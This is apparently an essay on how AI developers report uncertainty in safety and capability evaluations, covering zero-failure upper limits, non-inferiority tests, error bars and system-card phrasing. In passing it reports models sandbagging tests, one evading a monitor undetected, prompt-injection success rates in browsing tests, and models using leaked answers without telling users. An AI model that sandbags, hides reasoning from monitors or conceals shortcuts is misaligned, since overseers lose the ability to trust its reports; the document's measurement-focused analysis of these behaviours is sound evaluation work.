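A developer who claims that a new model is more capable than its predecessor has to show that the difference is real. For a safety claim, the developer often wants to show that a dangerous behaviour is absent, or that the new model is no less safe than the old one. Running few trials makes the capability claim harder to support but the safety claim easier to report, because a small sample will seldom include a rare failure or show a significant difference.

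### What zero failures can rule out

Suppose a model gives no unsafe answers in 50 trials. The usual formula and the bootstrap both give an error bar of zero length, as they do for a perfect score on a small benchmark. But a model that gives unsafe answers 2% of the time has a 36% chance of giving none in 50 independent trials.

A clean result does set an upper limit on the failure rate. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

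upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

| Trials without a failure | Usual 95% interval | One-sided 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% to 0% | 5.8% |
| 300 | 0% to 0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0% to 0% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0% to 0% | 0.03% |

Medical researchers routinely use the rule. In planning *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, researchers calculated that finding no liver problems in 1,250 patients would give them 95% confidence that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators expect this calculation when a suspected side effect never appears in trials.

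Reports still need to state the confidence level, because the upper limit depends on it. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that works at any level, and at 99% the limit for 50 trials with no observed events rises to 8.8%. *Early clinical experience with a novel automated fecal management system* reports upper limits for its zero counts and warns that a zero count does not establish a true rate of zero. However, it describes 3/n as the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, which should be about 3.7/n.

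When a study reports "no serious adverse effects", *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* suggests asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. These questions also apply to AI. Anthropic checked Claude Mythos 5.1 for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. A grader model reviewed 500 transcripts from chemical and biological evaluations and 300 from cybersecurity evaluations, and rated none of them above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. If the grader detects every case, the upper limits on the sandbagging rate are 0.6% and 1.0%. If it detects only one case in ten, they are about 6% and 10%.

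Graders may well miss cases. When OpenAI pushed its model GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, the model was able to sandbag undetected.

The number of trials can also overstate the evidence. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 in 110 browsing environments containing hidden malicious instructions, with 10 attack attempts in each. With its strongest safeguards on, none of the 1,100 attempts succeeded. The upper limit on the success rate is 0.27% if the attempts are independent and 2.7% if each environment counts as one trial. Without the safeguards, 29 attempts succeeded, all in 10 of the environments. If successes cluster as much with the safeguards on, the 1,100 attempts are equivalent to at most about 400 independent ones, and the upper limit is at least 0.7%.

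Small failure rates matter because an attacker can keep trying. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the system card, points out that a 0.1% failure rate is still very different from 0%. At that rate, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Perfect scores with no error bar

In the child safety and self-harm tables of Anthropic's card, scores of 0% and 100% have no ±, while nearly perfect scores do. One table reports how often models responded appropriately throughout long conversations about suicide and self-harm. On claude.ai, Claude Fable 5 scored 100% and Fable 5.1 scored 94% (± 7%).

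The ± figures in that table roughly match 95% intervals from 50 independent conversations. If there were 50 conversations, the older model's perfect score would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.8%, and the decline would be from no failures to three, with a p-value of about 0.24. A reader who takes the 100% as exact will therefore be too sure that the new model is worse. But the result doesn't show that the new model is equally safe.

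### A rise that is not significant

Suppose an old model gives 2 unsafe answers to 200 questions and a new model gives 6. If the two models were equally safe, eight unsafe answers would split at least this unevenly about 28% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. An evaluator could therefore report "no significant difference".

The unsafe rate has nevertheless tripled, from 1% to 3%. The usual 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.7 percentage points to a rise of 4.7. With 200 questions per model, the difference would be significant on this test only if the new model gave at least 10 unsafe answers, five times as many as the old one. With 2,000 questions per model and the same rates (20 and 60 unsafe answers), p would be below 0.0001.

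The child safety results in Anthropic's card are an example. In long conversations without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 84% of the time (± 6%), compared with 89% (± 5%) for Mythos 5. Anthropic describes such differences as "within the margin of error". If the ± figures are 95% intervals from independent samples, the change could be between a fall of 12.8 points and a rise of 2.8. The description is accurate but leaves out the possibility of a substantial decline.

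Developers sometimes summarise a non-significant difference as a similarity. Anthropic gave models coding tasks whose solutions had leaked into the files, and measured how often they used a leaked answer without telling the user. Mythos 5.1 did so 70.1% of the time, more often than three earlier models. In the detailed discussion, Anthropic says that these differences were not significant "due to the small sample size", but does not give the size. In the list of key findings, it says only that the rates were "similar to previous models", apart from a significantly higher rate for Claude Opus 5.

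Whether two results count as similar can also depend on the unit of analysis. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1's results in long conversations as "quantitatively comparable" to those of Mythos 5, with worse performance in three areas. Influence operations are not among them, yet *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that the rate of appropriate responses in that area fell from 79% for Fable 5 to 65% for Fable 5.1. The test has 16 scenarios with 10 conversations each. The p-value for the drop is about 0.005 if all 160 conversations are independent, but about 0.37 if the 10 conversations in each scenario always turn out the same way.

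### Stating a tolerable difference first

A non-inferiority test checks whether something new is no worse than what it replaces, within a set margin. The evaluator first chooses the margin, which is the largest worsening they would tolerate. The null hypothesis is that the new model is worse by at least this margin, and the evaluator rejects it only if the upper confidence limit for the worsening is below the margin. An equivalence test sets a margin in both directions and tests whether two models are practically the same.

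With these tests, a small sample makes it harder to claim that a new model is no worse. Suppose the margin is a rise of 1 percentage point. If the old model gave 2 unsafe answers in 200 and the new one gave 6, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the rise is 4.3 points, so the new model fails. Even if both models gave 2 unsafe answers, the limit would be about 1.6 points, and the evaluator would have to ask more questions before making the claim.

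The table shows roughly how many questions each model needs if both have a true unsafe rate of 1% and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of passing the test. The numbers are for unpaired results and a one-sided 5% significance level.

| Tolerable rise | Questions per model |
|---|---|
| 3 points | 140 |
| 2 points | 310 |
| 1 point | 1,220 |
| 0.5 points | 4,900 |

Choosing the margin means weighing the consequences of each kind of error, as Neyman and Pearson demanded. A false alarm delays a safe model, while a miss releases one that is less safe than its predecessor. A developer might tolerate a rise of several points in curt replies but only a tiny rise in help with biological weapons. The 5% level limits false alarms in an ordinary test of "no difference" and misses in a non-inferiority test.

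No statistical formula can supply the margin, and a developer could choose a generous one after seeing the results, so the evaluator has to state it beforehand, as the methoxyflurane study did when planning its sample size. Publishing a margin may be awkward because it means saying how much extra harm is acceptable. But a developer who releases a model after a non-significant decline has also accepted an unstated risk of harm.

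In its April card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports scoring about 1,000 conversations per model on 15 measures of how well the model follows its constitution, the document that describes its intended values. Mythos Preview had the best score on eight measures and was "statistically equivalent" to the next-best model on the other seven. The card doesn't state how large a difference would still count as equivalent, so the phrase probably means only that the differences were not statistically significant. With samples of this size, the differences may well have been too small to matter, but to check this, readers need the intervals for those differences.

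### "Within error bars" and "statistically tied"

The Fable 5.1 card includes results from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The net score is the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones, and a model can abstain without losing points. Anthropic reports a net score of 0.57 for Mythos 5.1, slightly below Mythos 5 "although within error bars". Neither the text nor the chart captions give the number of questions or explain the bars. If the test had 500 questions, a 95% interval around 0.57 could be as wide as ±0.07.

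The net score can also hide a change that matters for safety. Suppose one model answers 70% of questions correctly and 10% incorrectly, and another answers 76% correctly and 16% incorrectly. Both have a net score of 0.60, but the second gives 60% more incorrect answers. Anthropic does report that Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. An evaluator worried about false information should put the error bar on the rate of incorrect answers.

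The phrase "statistically tied" has better support. Anthropic's automated behavioral audit scores measures of the model's apparent welfare, such as signs of positive or negative emotion, from 1 to 10. On most of these measures, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 was "statistically tied with or better than" Opus 5. It lists the exceptions, including higher internal conflict, and gives the scores for apparent wellbeing (6.83 against 7.15).

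The audit is large enough for a tie to be informative. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a tie rules out a true difference of more than about 0.2 points, which is close to equivalence for most purposes. This holds even if both investigations of each scenario always gave the same score.

However, an average is a poor measure of rare behaviour. If a model behaved perfectly in 999 investigations out of 1,000 and scored the worst possible 10 in the other, its average misconduct score would rise by only 0.009 points. Two models could have nearly the same average even if only one of them occasionally did something terrible.

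### An observation left out as "within noise"

Before publishing the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to many internal discussions and asked it to check the draft alignment section for misrepresentations and omissions. Mythos 5 wrote that the section was accurate but left out a "borderline, within-noise audit observation" about sensitive content. It added that safeguards in Anthropic's products had since addressed the issue. Anthropic published the review and replied that it had not mentioned the observation because it was within noise. Neither the review nor the reply names the measure or gives the size of the effect.

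There is a reasonable case for leaving such results out of the prose, since the audit has several dozen measures. If there were 40 and nothing had really changed, about one would look significantly worse by chance, and a report that discussed every fluctuation would bury the important results. But "within noise" means the data are compatible with no change, not that they rule out a harmful one. Anthropic discusses other small differences in the same card, such as how often hidden instructions succeeded when the models operated a computer. It reports 2 successes in 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 and 5 in 2,800 against Opus 5, and says noise could explain the gap. Readers can check that claim because they have both counts.

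The review also noted that the draft's list of blind spots did not mention the thin coverage of some rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that its main internal discussion had been about behaviours so rare that "no feasible number of investigations" could characterise them well, which it regards as an inherent limitation of behavioural tests.

The arithmetic supports Anthropic. If a behaviour never appears in 4,100 independent investigations, its true rate could be up to about 0.07%, or 1 in 1,370. A behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations would have only a 0.4% chance of appearing in the audit. Anthropic would need about three million investigations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and a widely used model could have that many conversations in a short time.

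Evaluators can get more evidence by concentrating on situations likely to provoke the behaviour, or by monitoring actual use. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found some misbehaviour in fewer than 0.001% of completions, so it must have checked more than 100,000 completions to find even one case. The same monitoring found no sandbagging or overtly malicious actions. If it would have caught every case and the completions were independent, the upper limit on the rate of each is below 0.003%. This is a rough estimate, and Anthropic could allow a better one by publishing the number of completions.

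A model might also deliberately misbehave so rarely that testers miss it. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could do this by telling it to take a particular action 1% of the time. In three settings where the model had to find its own source of randomness, it never took the action in 4,000 samples. This puts an upper limit of about 0.07% on the rate, far below the 1% target, so the result is good evidence that the model could not follow the instruction in those settings. It doesn't rule out that the model could act at a much lower rate.

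### How OpenAI reports absence

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports a decline on hateful images and text that was not statistically significant but could still be substantial. If, for example, each model had received 200 prompts and responded safely about 95% of the time, a fall of 4 percentage points would not have been significant in an unpaired test, and the 95% confidence interval would have included a fall of 8 points.

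OpenAI is more careful in the card about results in which no failures appeared. Six days after publishing it, OpenAI expanded its discussion of limitations and wrote in the change log that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It advised readers to weigh such results alongside the failures that remain, signs that the model knows it is being tested, and the limits of monitoring. Anthropic similarly lists seven blind spots of its behavioral audit.

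In the overview of the same card, though, OpenAI says it has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and takes this as a sign that the risk of evading monitors "may largely be bounded to lower reasoning tasks". "May" is an appropriate hedge, but OpenAI doesn't state in the overview how many samples it checked or how often its methods would detect hidden reasoning, so a reader can't work out an upper limit on how often Astra hides it.

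### A "dishonesty rate" of 80%

The label on a safety figure can also mislead. In the Claude Mythos Preview card, Anthropic tested whether models would reject made-up concepts by asking about each one directly, then asking a second question that assumed it was real. A model counted as dishonest if it rejected the concept at first but then answered as if it were real. The chart is captioned "Dishonesty rate", and Mythos Preview has the highest value, 80.0%.

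The text beside the chart describes Mythos Preview as the most consistent model and the most likely to push back on false premises, so the chart almost certainly shows the honesty rate, which would make the dishonesty rate 20%. A nearby chart of hallucinations seems to have the same fault. It is captioned "Hallucination rate" and Mythos Preview has the highest bars, but Anthropic writes that the model had the lowest rate in both tests. The card's change log of 8 April lists four corrections, none to these charts.

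## Whether AI reporting is a ritual, and what reporting rules would change

Gigerenzer describes researchers who carry out a procedure because others expect it and who believe it tells them more than it does. Missing details alone don't show that AI developers do this, and a mislabelled chart may be simple carelessness.

### The four marks

AI reporting does not fit the repetition in the null ritual well. The ritual's last step is to perform the procedure every time, but Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16% of benchmark papers. Reporting them is therefore not yet a ritual, though it may be becoming one, since Chandrahas writes that reviewers increasingly ask for error bars.

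AI reporting has several special numbers. METR and Anthropic use 95%, Epoch AI uses 90% for its index, and Google DeepMind has used one standard error. Psychologists used the 5% level to decide whether a result counted. A 95% error bar becomes that kind of cutoff only when a developer writes that two scores are "within error bars". The reader then no longer learns how large the difference might be.

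Fear of sanctions depends on who publishes. No editor can reject a company's system card, but academic authors face reviewers. ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for language-processing conferences, tells reviewers to consider authors' answers to a checklist when evaluating papers. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, used a similar checklist in 2019. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that, for many of the questions, papers whose authors answered "yes" had a higher acceptance rate. This may be because better papers met more of the checklist's criteria, but authors who noticed the pattern still had a reason to answer "yes".

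Gigerenzer's argument depends mainly on researchers' wishful thinking, which is the hardest mark of a ritual to test for. His evidence came from questionnaires given to psychologists and their students, not AI developers, and what AI researchers write gives only hints of what they believe. *FACE* (2025), a paper on extracting concepts from neural networks, describes its error bars as "clearly labeled using the '±' notation", as if the symbol needed no explanation. But the same passage identifies the bars as standard deviations over five runs, so the writers knew what they meant. They seem to have forgotten that someone reading the tables might not know, which is a different mistake from believing that a ± proves a result.

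### An unexplained bar and a missing bar

Gigerenzer's account of statistical rituals fits an error bar that someone added without deciding what it should measure. Anthropic's standard error of 1.6 to 2 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 may be an example, if its staff counted trials out of habit. The account does not fit a missing error bar, because nobody carried out a procedure.

*Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) counts these faults separately in a small sample of 46 papers from one field. Eighteen (39.1%) reported no uncertainty at all, more than the ten (21.7%) that gave a ± without making clear whether it was a standard deviation. Another 11 reported a standard deviation. The study also checked whether 21 papers, apparently these last two groups combined, explained how they calculated the standard deviation, and 17 did not.

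"Ritual" would explain very little if it covered every habit, which is a reason not to extend Gigerenzer's account to missing error bars. That extension would treat bold type as the ritual, since developers routinely print one score per model and bold the highest, and readers take that model to be the best. Missing bars and bars added by rote also need different remedies. Developers who omit bars need to calculate the uncertainty, while those who add them by rote have already done so and need to decide what the calculation is for.

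### Marketing, cost and space

Companies have a commercial reason to leave out uncertainty. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that AI labs promote new models with coding scores and customers use the same scores to choose tools. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviewed about 100 studies and found that commercial and competitive pressures shape benchmark practice.

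Marketing could explain why Anthropic's summary table has bold type and no error bars, even though later charts in the same card have error bars. It doesn't explain why Anthropic printed Claude Fable 5's 100% on conversations about suicide and self-harm without a ±, since the omission makes the newer model's 94% look like a definite decline. Nor does it explain why so many academic papers leave out uncertainty, since their authors usually have no model to sell.

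Repeated runs can take a lot of computing time. *Quantum-Inspired Score-Based Variational Inference* (2026) attributes its small number of repetitions in some large experiments to the computation required. If each of the 34 jobs in FrontierSWE takes a model 20 hours, one pass through the benchmark takes 680 hours and five passes take 3,400. But an evaluator can estimate the standard error for generalized accuracy from a single pass, and can state the number of questions without any extra runs.

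Lack of space is a reasonable excuse for leaving error bars off some charts. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, left them out where they "would clutter the plots visually". Some of their plots show seven model sizes at once. Each curve is averaged over 5,000 texts, so the bars would probably have been short anyway. An appendix can provide the missing space. Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni (2026), in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, use one to reprint two panels of a crowded figure with 95% intervals.

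None of these explanations works well for an unlabelled error bar, because whoever made it has already done the runs, found room on the chart and accepted that readers will see the uncertainty. Better explanations are habit and forgetting that readers don't know how the bar was made.

### The NeurIPS checklist

Of all the institutions in AI research, NeurIPS comes closest to an editor who demands error bars. NeurIPS (2021) introduced a checklist for submitted papers, written with input from dozens of researchers and partly copied from earlier checklists. The computer scientist Ben Recht describes how it grew. According to Recht (2025), in *Standard Error of What Now*, it had a single line about error bars in 2021. A mention of statistical significance followed in 2023, and detailed instructions in 2024. Authors should now:

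- state which sources of variation the error bars cover;
- explain how they calculated the bars and what they assumed;
- make clear whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error;
- label bars of one standard error as such;
- avoid symmetric bars that include impossible values.

An evaluator who followed these instructions would supply most of the information missing from a bare ±. The last instruction would rule out intervals that extend above 100%. But the instructions on error bars do not mention the number of questions or the difference between two models.

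Recht considers the whole exercise bureaucratic and says it supports his view that statistics is "a bunch of arbitrary rules we use for approval". The statistician Andrew Gelman disagrees with that view of statistics. In *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes* (2025), he agrees with Recht about the checklist, calling it "a nightmare of bureaucratic red tape", but argues that checklists can be useful, depending on what is in them.

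Gelman particularly dislikes an instruction to prefer a "2-sigma error bar" to a "96% CI" when authors haven't checked that errors follow a bell curve. He asks why the committee didn't write 95.4%, the share of a bell curve within two standard errors of its centre. The 96% figure is silly, but the instruction makes sense because "two standard errors" describes what the authors calculated. "96%" is a claim about how often such intervals contain the true value, and it depends on the errors following a bell curve.

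Authors face only a mild threat for answering "no" on the checklist. In the version that Kim and colleagues completed, the guidelines warn that reviewers will look unfavorably on a "no" about whether the abstract matches the results, or about reproducibility in a paper with experiments. The item on error bars has no such warning. NeurIPS has told reviewers to "feel free" to use the checklist as a tool. Authors can therefore admit that they have no error bars. *UGG* (2026), a paper on a model of geometry, does so with a plain "no".

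### How authors answer

On the 2019 checklist, authors considered a clear definition of their metrics and statistics relevant for 87% of submissions, but said error bars were not applicable for 36%. So for at least 23% of submissions, authors thought they had statistics to define but no use for error bars. Of the reviewers who answered a question about the checklist, only 34% found it useful for evaluating a submission.

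Answers to the later, longer checklist vary widely in quality, and the best are short. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) states that its shaded regions show the mean ± 1.96 standard errors across 20 independent runs. That one sentence gives the kind of bar, the number of runs and the source of variation. Cao and colleagues tested four families of language models but answered "NA", which the guidelines reserve for papers without experiments.

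Other authors follow the instructions but don't report the most important choice. Kim and colleagues report 95% intervals from 10,000 bootstrap samples. In one of their experiments, a model made 10 attempts at each of 50 programming tasks. They don't say in their answer whether they resampled tasks or attempts, a choice that can more than double the width of an interval.

Ryu and Yanaka (2026), in *VocalGrad*, tested whether audio models can hear a sound changing, such as getting louder or quieter. Each of their nine categories has 2,400 clips, made up of 24 variants of each of the same 100 recordings. They answered "yes" and put binomial 95% intervals, which assume independent results, in an appendix. At a score of 50%, such an interval is about ±2.0 points. If 10% of the variance lay between recordings, it should be about ±3.6 points.

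The binomial interval could also be too long. Half of the variants of every recording increase and half decrease, so a model that always answers "increase" scores exactly 50% on each recording. A new set of recordings would not change its score. In a smaller test with pure tones, two of the five models scored exactly 50.0% in all four categories. An author has to look at the design and the answers to tell whether the interval is too short or too long, but can answer "yes" on the checklist without doing so.

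The checklist can also allow for judgment. *Rollout Cards* (2026), which proposes a reporting standard for research on AI agents, re-graded existing results with a fixed procedure. It answers "yes" on the checklist but explains that the re-grading involved no randomness, so it reports exact denominators and changes in score and ranking instead of error bars. Gigerenzer's toolbox is meant to encourage this kind of decision.

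### Standard errors or 95% intervals

The most visible disagreement about reporting rules is over which number to publish. Miller recommends printing the standard error beside every score, while *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* argues for labelled 95% intervals on charts. A labelled interval is harder to mistake for a narrower one, but a standard error is easier to reuse, because readers can combine two of them to judge the difference between scores or convert one to an interval at any confidence level.

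An interval also works on the small benchmarks that Bowyer and colleagues worry about, where the usual standard error can be zero. For 20 passes out of 20, a 95% Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. For a score of 64% on 400 questions, either a standard error or an interval is fine, as long as the report says which it is.

Readers who compare models by checking whether 95% intervals overlap are too cautious, so Arawjo suggests that a gradient plot might start to fade at the 90% interval instead. When two independent 90% intervals just touch, p is about 0.02, which is closer to 0.05 than the p-value when two 95% intervals just touch.

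Neither rule specifies the unit of analysis. Anthropic already labels its figure for Terminal-Bench 4.0 as a standard error. If Anthropic multiplied it by 1.96 and drew it as a 95% interval, the bar would still be too short for generalized accuracy, by the same factor as the standard error is now.

### What software decides

According to *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, the statistical tools already exist but researchers have adopted them unevenly. Chandrahas blames the inconvenience of authors having to program the tests themselves. His package evalci takes a table with one row for each model's result on each question and returns a finished claim. In his example, model A beats model B by 3.1 points, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 5.0, p = 0.002 and n = 1,319.

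evalci computes the p-value from the difference between the two models' results on each question. If the models were equally good, each difference would be as likely to favour one as the other, so the package randomly flips the signs of the differences many times and counts how often the average gap is at least as large as the real one. With 12 or fewer questions, it tries every combination of signs, at most 4,096.

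This removes a lot of work that requires no judgment, and fewer people will make arithmetic mistakes. Geoffrey Loftus would not have needed to calculate about 100 confidence intervals for his authors. But some of the defaults resemble the old ritual. In one sample output, an asterisk follows p = 0.025, presumably to mark significance at the 5% level. When a user compares several models, evalci corrects for every possible pair by default, which is too strict for a company that planned only one comparison.

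The user also has to recognise when questions are related. Chandrahas warns that the package's simpler intervals assume independent results, and the package has a separate function that resamples whole groups. An evaluator who enters 990 trials of 66 tasks as 990 questions will get a well-formatted sentence with the wrong interval.

Documentation can make this harder to notice. The package evaluma ranks models by their wins and losses on many datasets. Its documentation page, *Ranking Models by Head-to-Head Dominance*, says that the bootstrap resamples results within each dataset and that this captures uncertainty about which datasets drive the ranking. It can't, because every dataset appears in every resample. Suppose there are two models, and one always wins on half the datasets while the other always wins on the rest. Every resample would have the same wins and losses, so the interval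 would have zero length, even though a different choice of datasets could put either model first.

Arawjo's package evalstats chooses its interval methods by simulating small samples that resemble evaluation data. This choice is worth automating because it has a right answer that most users don't know. The interval's target, however, depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. A package could set no default target and require the user to specify, before it produces an interval, whether the claim is about the questions in the evaluation or about questions of that kind.

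### Large gaps, faulty questions and expert readers

One objection to all these rules is that many differences are too large for error bars to matter. In *VocalGrad*, human listeners were right 94.4% of the time and the best model 51.8%. No plausible correction to the intervals would change the conclusion that the humans did better. Recht makes a related point about the AIME mathematics test, which has 15 questions: "Just look at the answers!" This is good advice when the claim is that a model can solve a particular hard problem.

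It is less helpful for comparing two strong models. One question on a 15-question test counts for 6.7 percentage points, so a lead that looks large as a percentage may come from a single answer. Readers can see this if a report gives the number of questions, even without an error bar.

A more serious objection, made in *Metascience of Pull Requests* (Recht, 2025), is that random error is small compared with systematic error. Faults in a benchmark can easily outweigh sampling noise. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's 500 tasks have tests that reject correct solutions. A model that can solve 80% of the tasks will score about 76%, with a 95% interval from 72.3% to 79.7%, which just excludes the true 80%. With 5,000 tasks and the same share of faults, the interval shrinks to between 74.8% and 77.2%, which makes the wrong score look more precise.

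OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026. Ganhotra regards its retirement as the most visible example of long-standing problems with contamination and wrong answer keys. He proposes that every leaderboard be required to have an audit trail, including leakage checks and a second score on any cleaned-up set of questions. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* warns that faulty benchmarks can make weak models look good and penalise better ones.

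The computer scientist Moritz Hardt makes a more general version of this argument. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he considers benchmarks "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt writes that rankings of image-recognition models held up remarkably well on new data, although the models' scores did not. Researchers built a dataset, ImageNot, to be as different as possible from the standard ImageNet. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

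Hardt thinks this stability is now at risk, because developers train language models on much of the internet and some models have seen more material resembling the test than others. He compares them to students who prepared differently for an exam. He proposes giving every model the same extra training for the task before testing it, which outsiders can do only if the developer allows it. In benchmarks that combine many tasks, adding weak models to the comparison can also change the ranking of the strongest ones.

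Hardt's argument gives less reason to put an error bar around each score and more reason to report the difference between models. A score may not carry over to another dataset, and the difference is closer to what has carried over in the past. In the example with faulty tests, a second model that can solve 70% of the tasks would score about 66.5%, so a true gap of 10 points would shrink only to 9.5. But if one model had been trained on the answers, the interval for the gap would be wrong too.

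People can also mistake an error bar for a measure of all the uncertainty in a result. A commenter on *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models* (Hullman, 2025) objected that error bars create "a facade of rigor" while leaving most of the uncertainty unaddressed. Hullman shares some of this worry, but asks what critics would do instead to keep claims in line with the evidence. The objection is a good reason to state which uncertainties an error bar omits, but the bar is still worth reporting because even a benchmark with a sound answer key can have too few questions to give a precise score.

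Even experts need error bars to be labeled. The last objection is that they already know the conventions, but AI reporting has no single convention. Hullman, an expert on how people read uncertainty, complains of results where "you can't even tell what the stupid error bars represent".

### A caption

A caption can give readers most of what they need. For models A and B, which scored 64% and 58% on the same 400 questions, it could read:

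> The success rates are estimates for questions of this kind, treating these 400 as a random sample. Each model attempted each question once. The error bars are 95% confidence intervals from a bootstrap that resamples whole questions. Model A scored 6 percentage points higher than model B on the same questions (95% interval 1.2 to 10.8). The intervals do not account for leaked questions or errors in the answer key.

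An evaluator who cared only about these 400 questions would say so in the first sentence, run the model several times on each question, and bootstrap by resampling the trials within each question. For a safety test with no failures, the caption would give an upper limit on the failure rate instead of an error bar.

If NeurIPS or a regulator required this caption, some authors would copy it without thinking. Its first sentence is the easiest to copy, and someone could attach it to the 34 hand-picked jobs in FrontierSWE even though they are not a random sample. Software that added the caption automatically would make copying even easier.

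Readers could catch some of the other mistakes, which they could seldom do with a bare p < 0.05. A score of 64% on 400 independent questions implies a 95% interval of about ±4.7 points. If the bars on the chart were half that length, a reader would know that something in the caption was wrong. The rule should also let evaluators leave out an item if they give a reason, as *Rollout Cards* did.

Both Recht and Gelman are wary of requirements for researchers. Recht would accept only stronger norms of openness about code, data and models. AI companies are unlikely to publish their best models, but they could publish a file of each model's result on each question, with the questions numbered rather than quoted so that they don't leak. For A and B, the file would have 800 rows. Readers could then choose their own target and method and make the paired comparison themselves.
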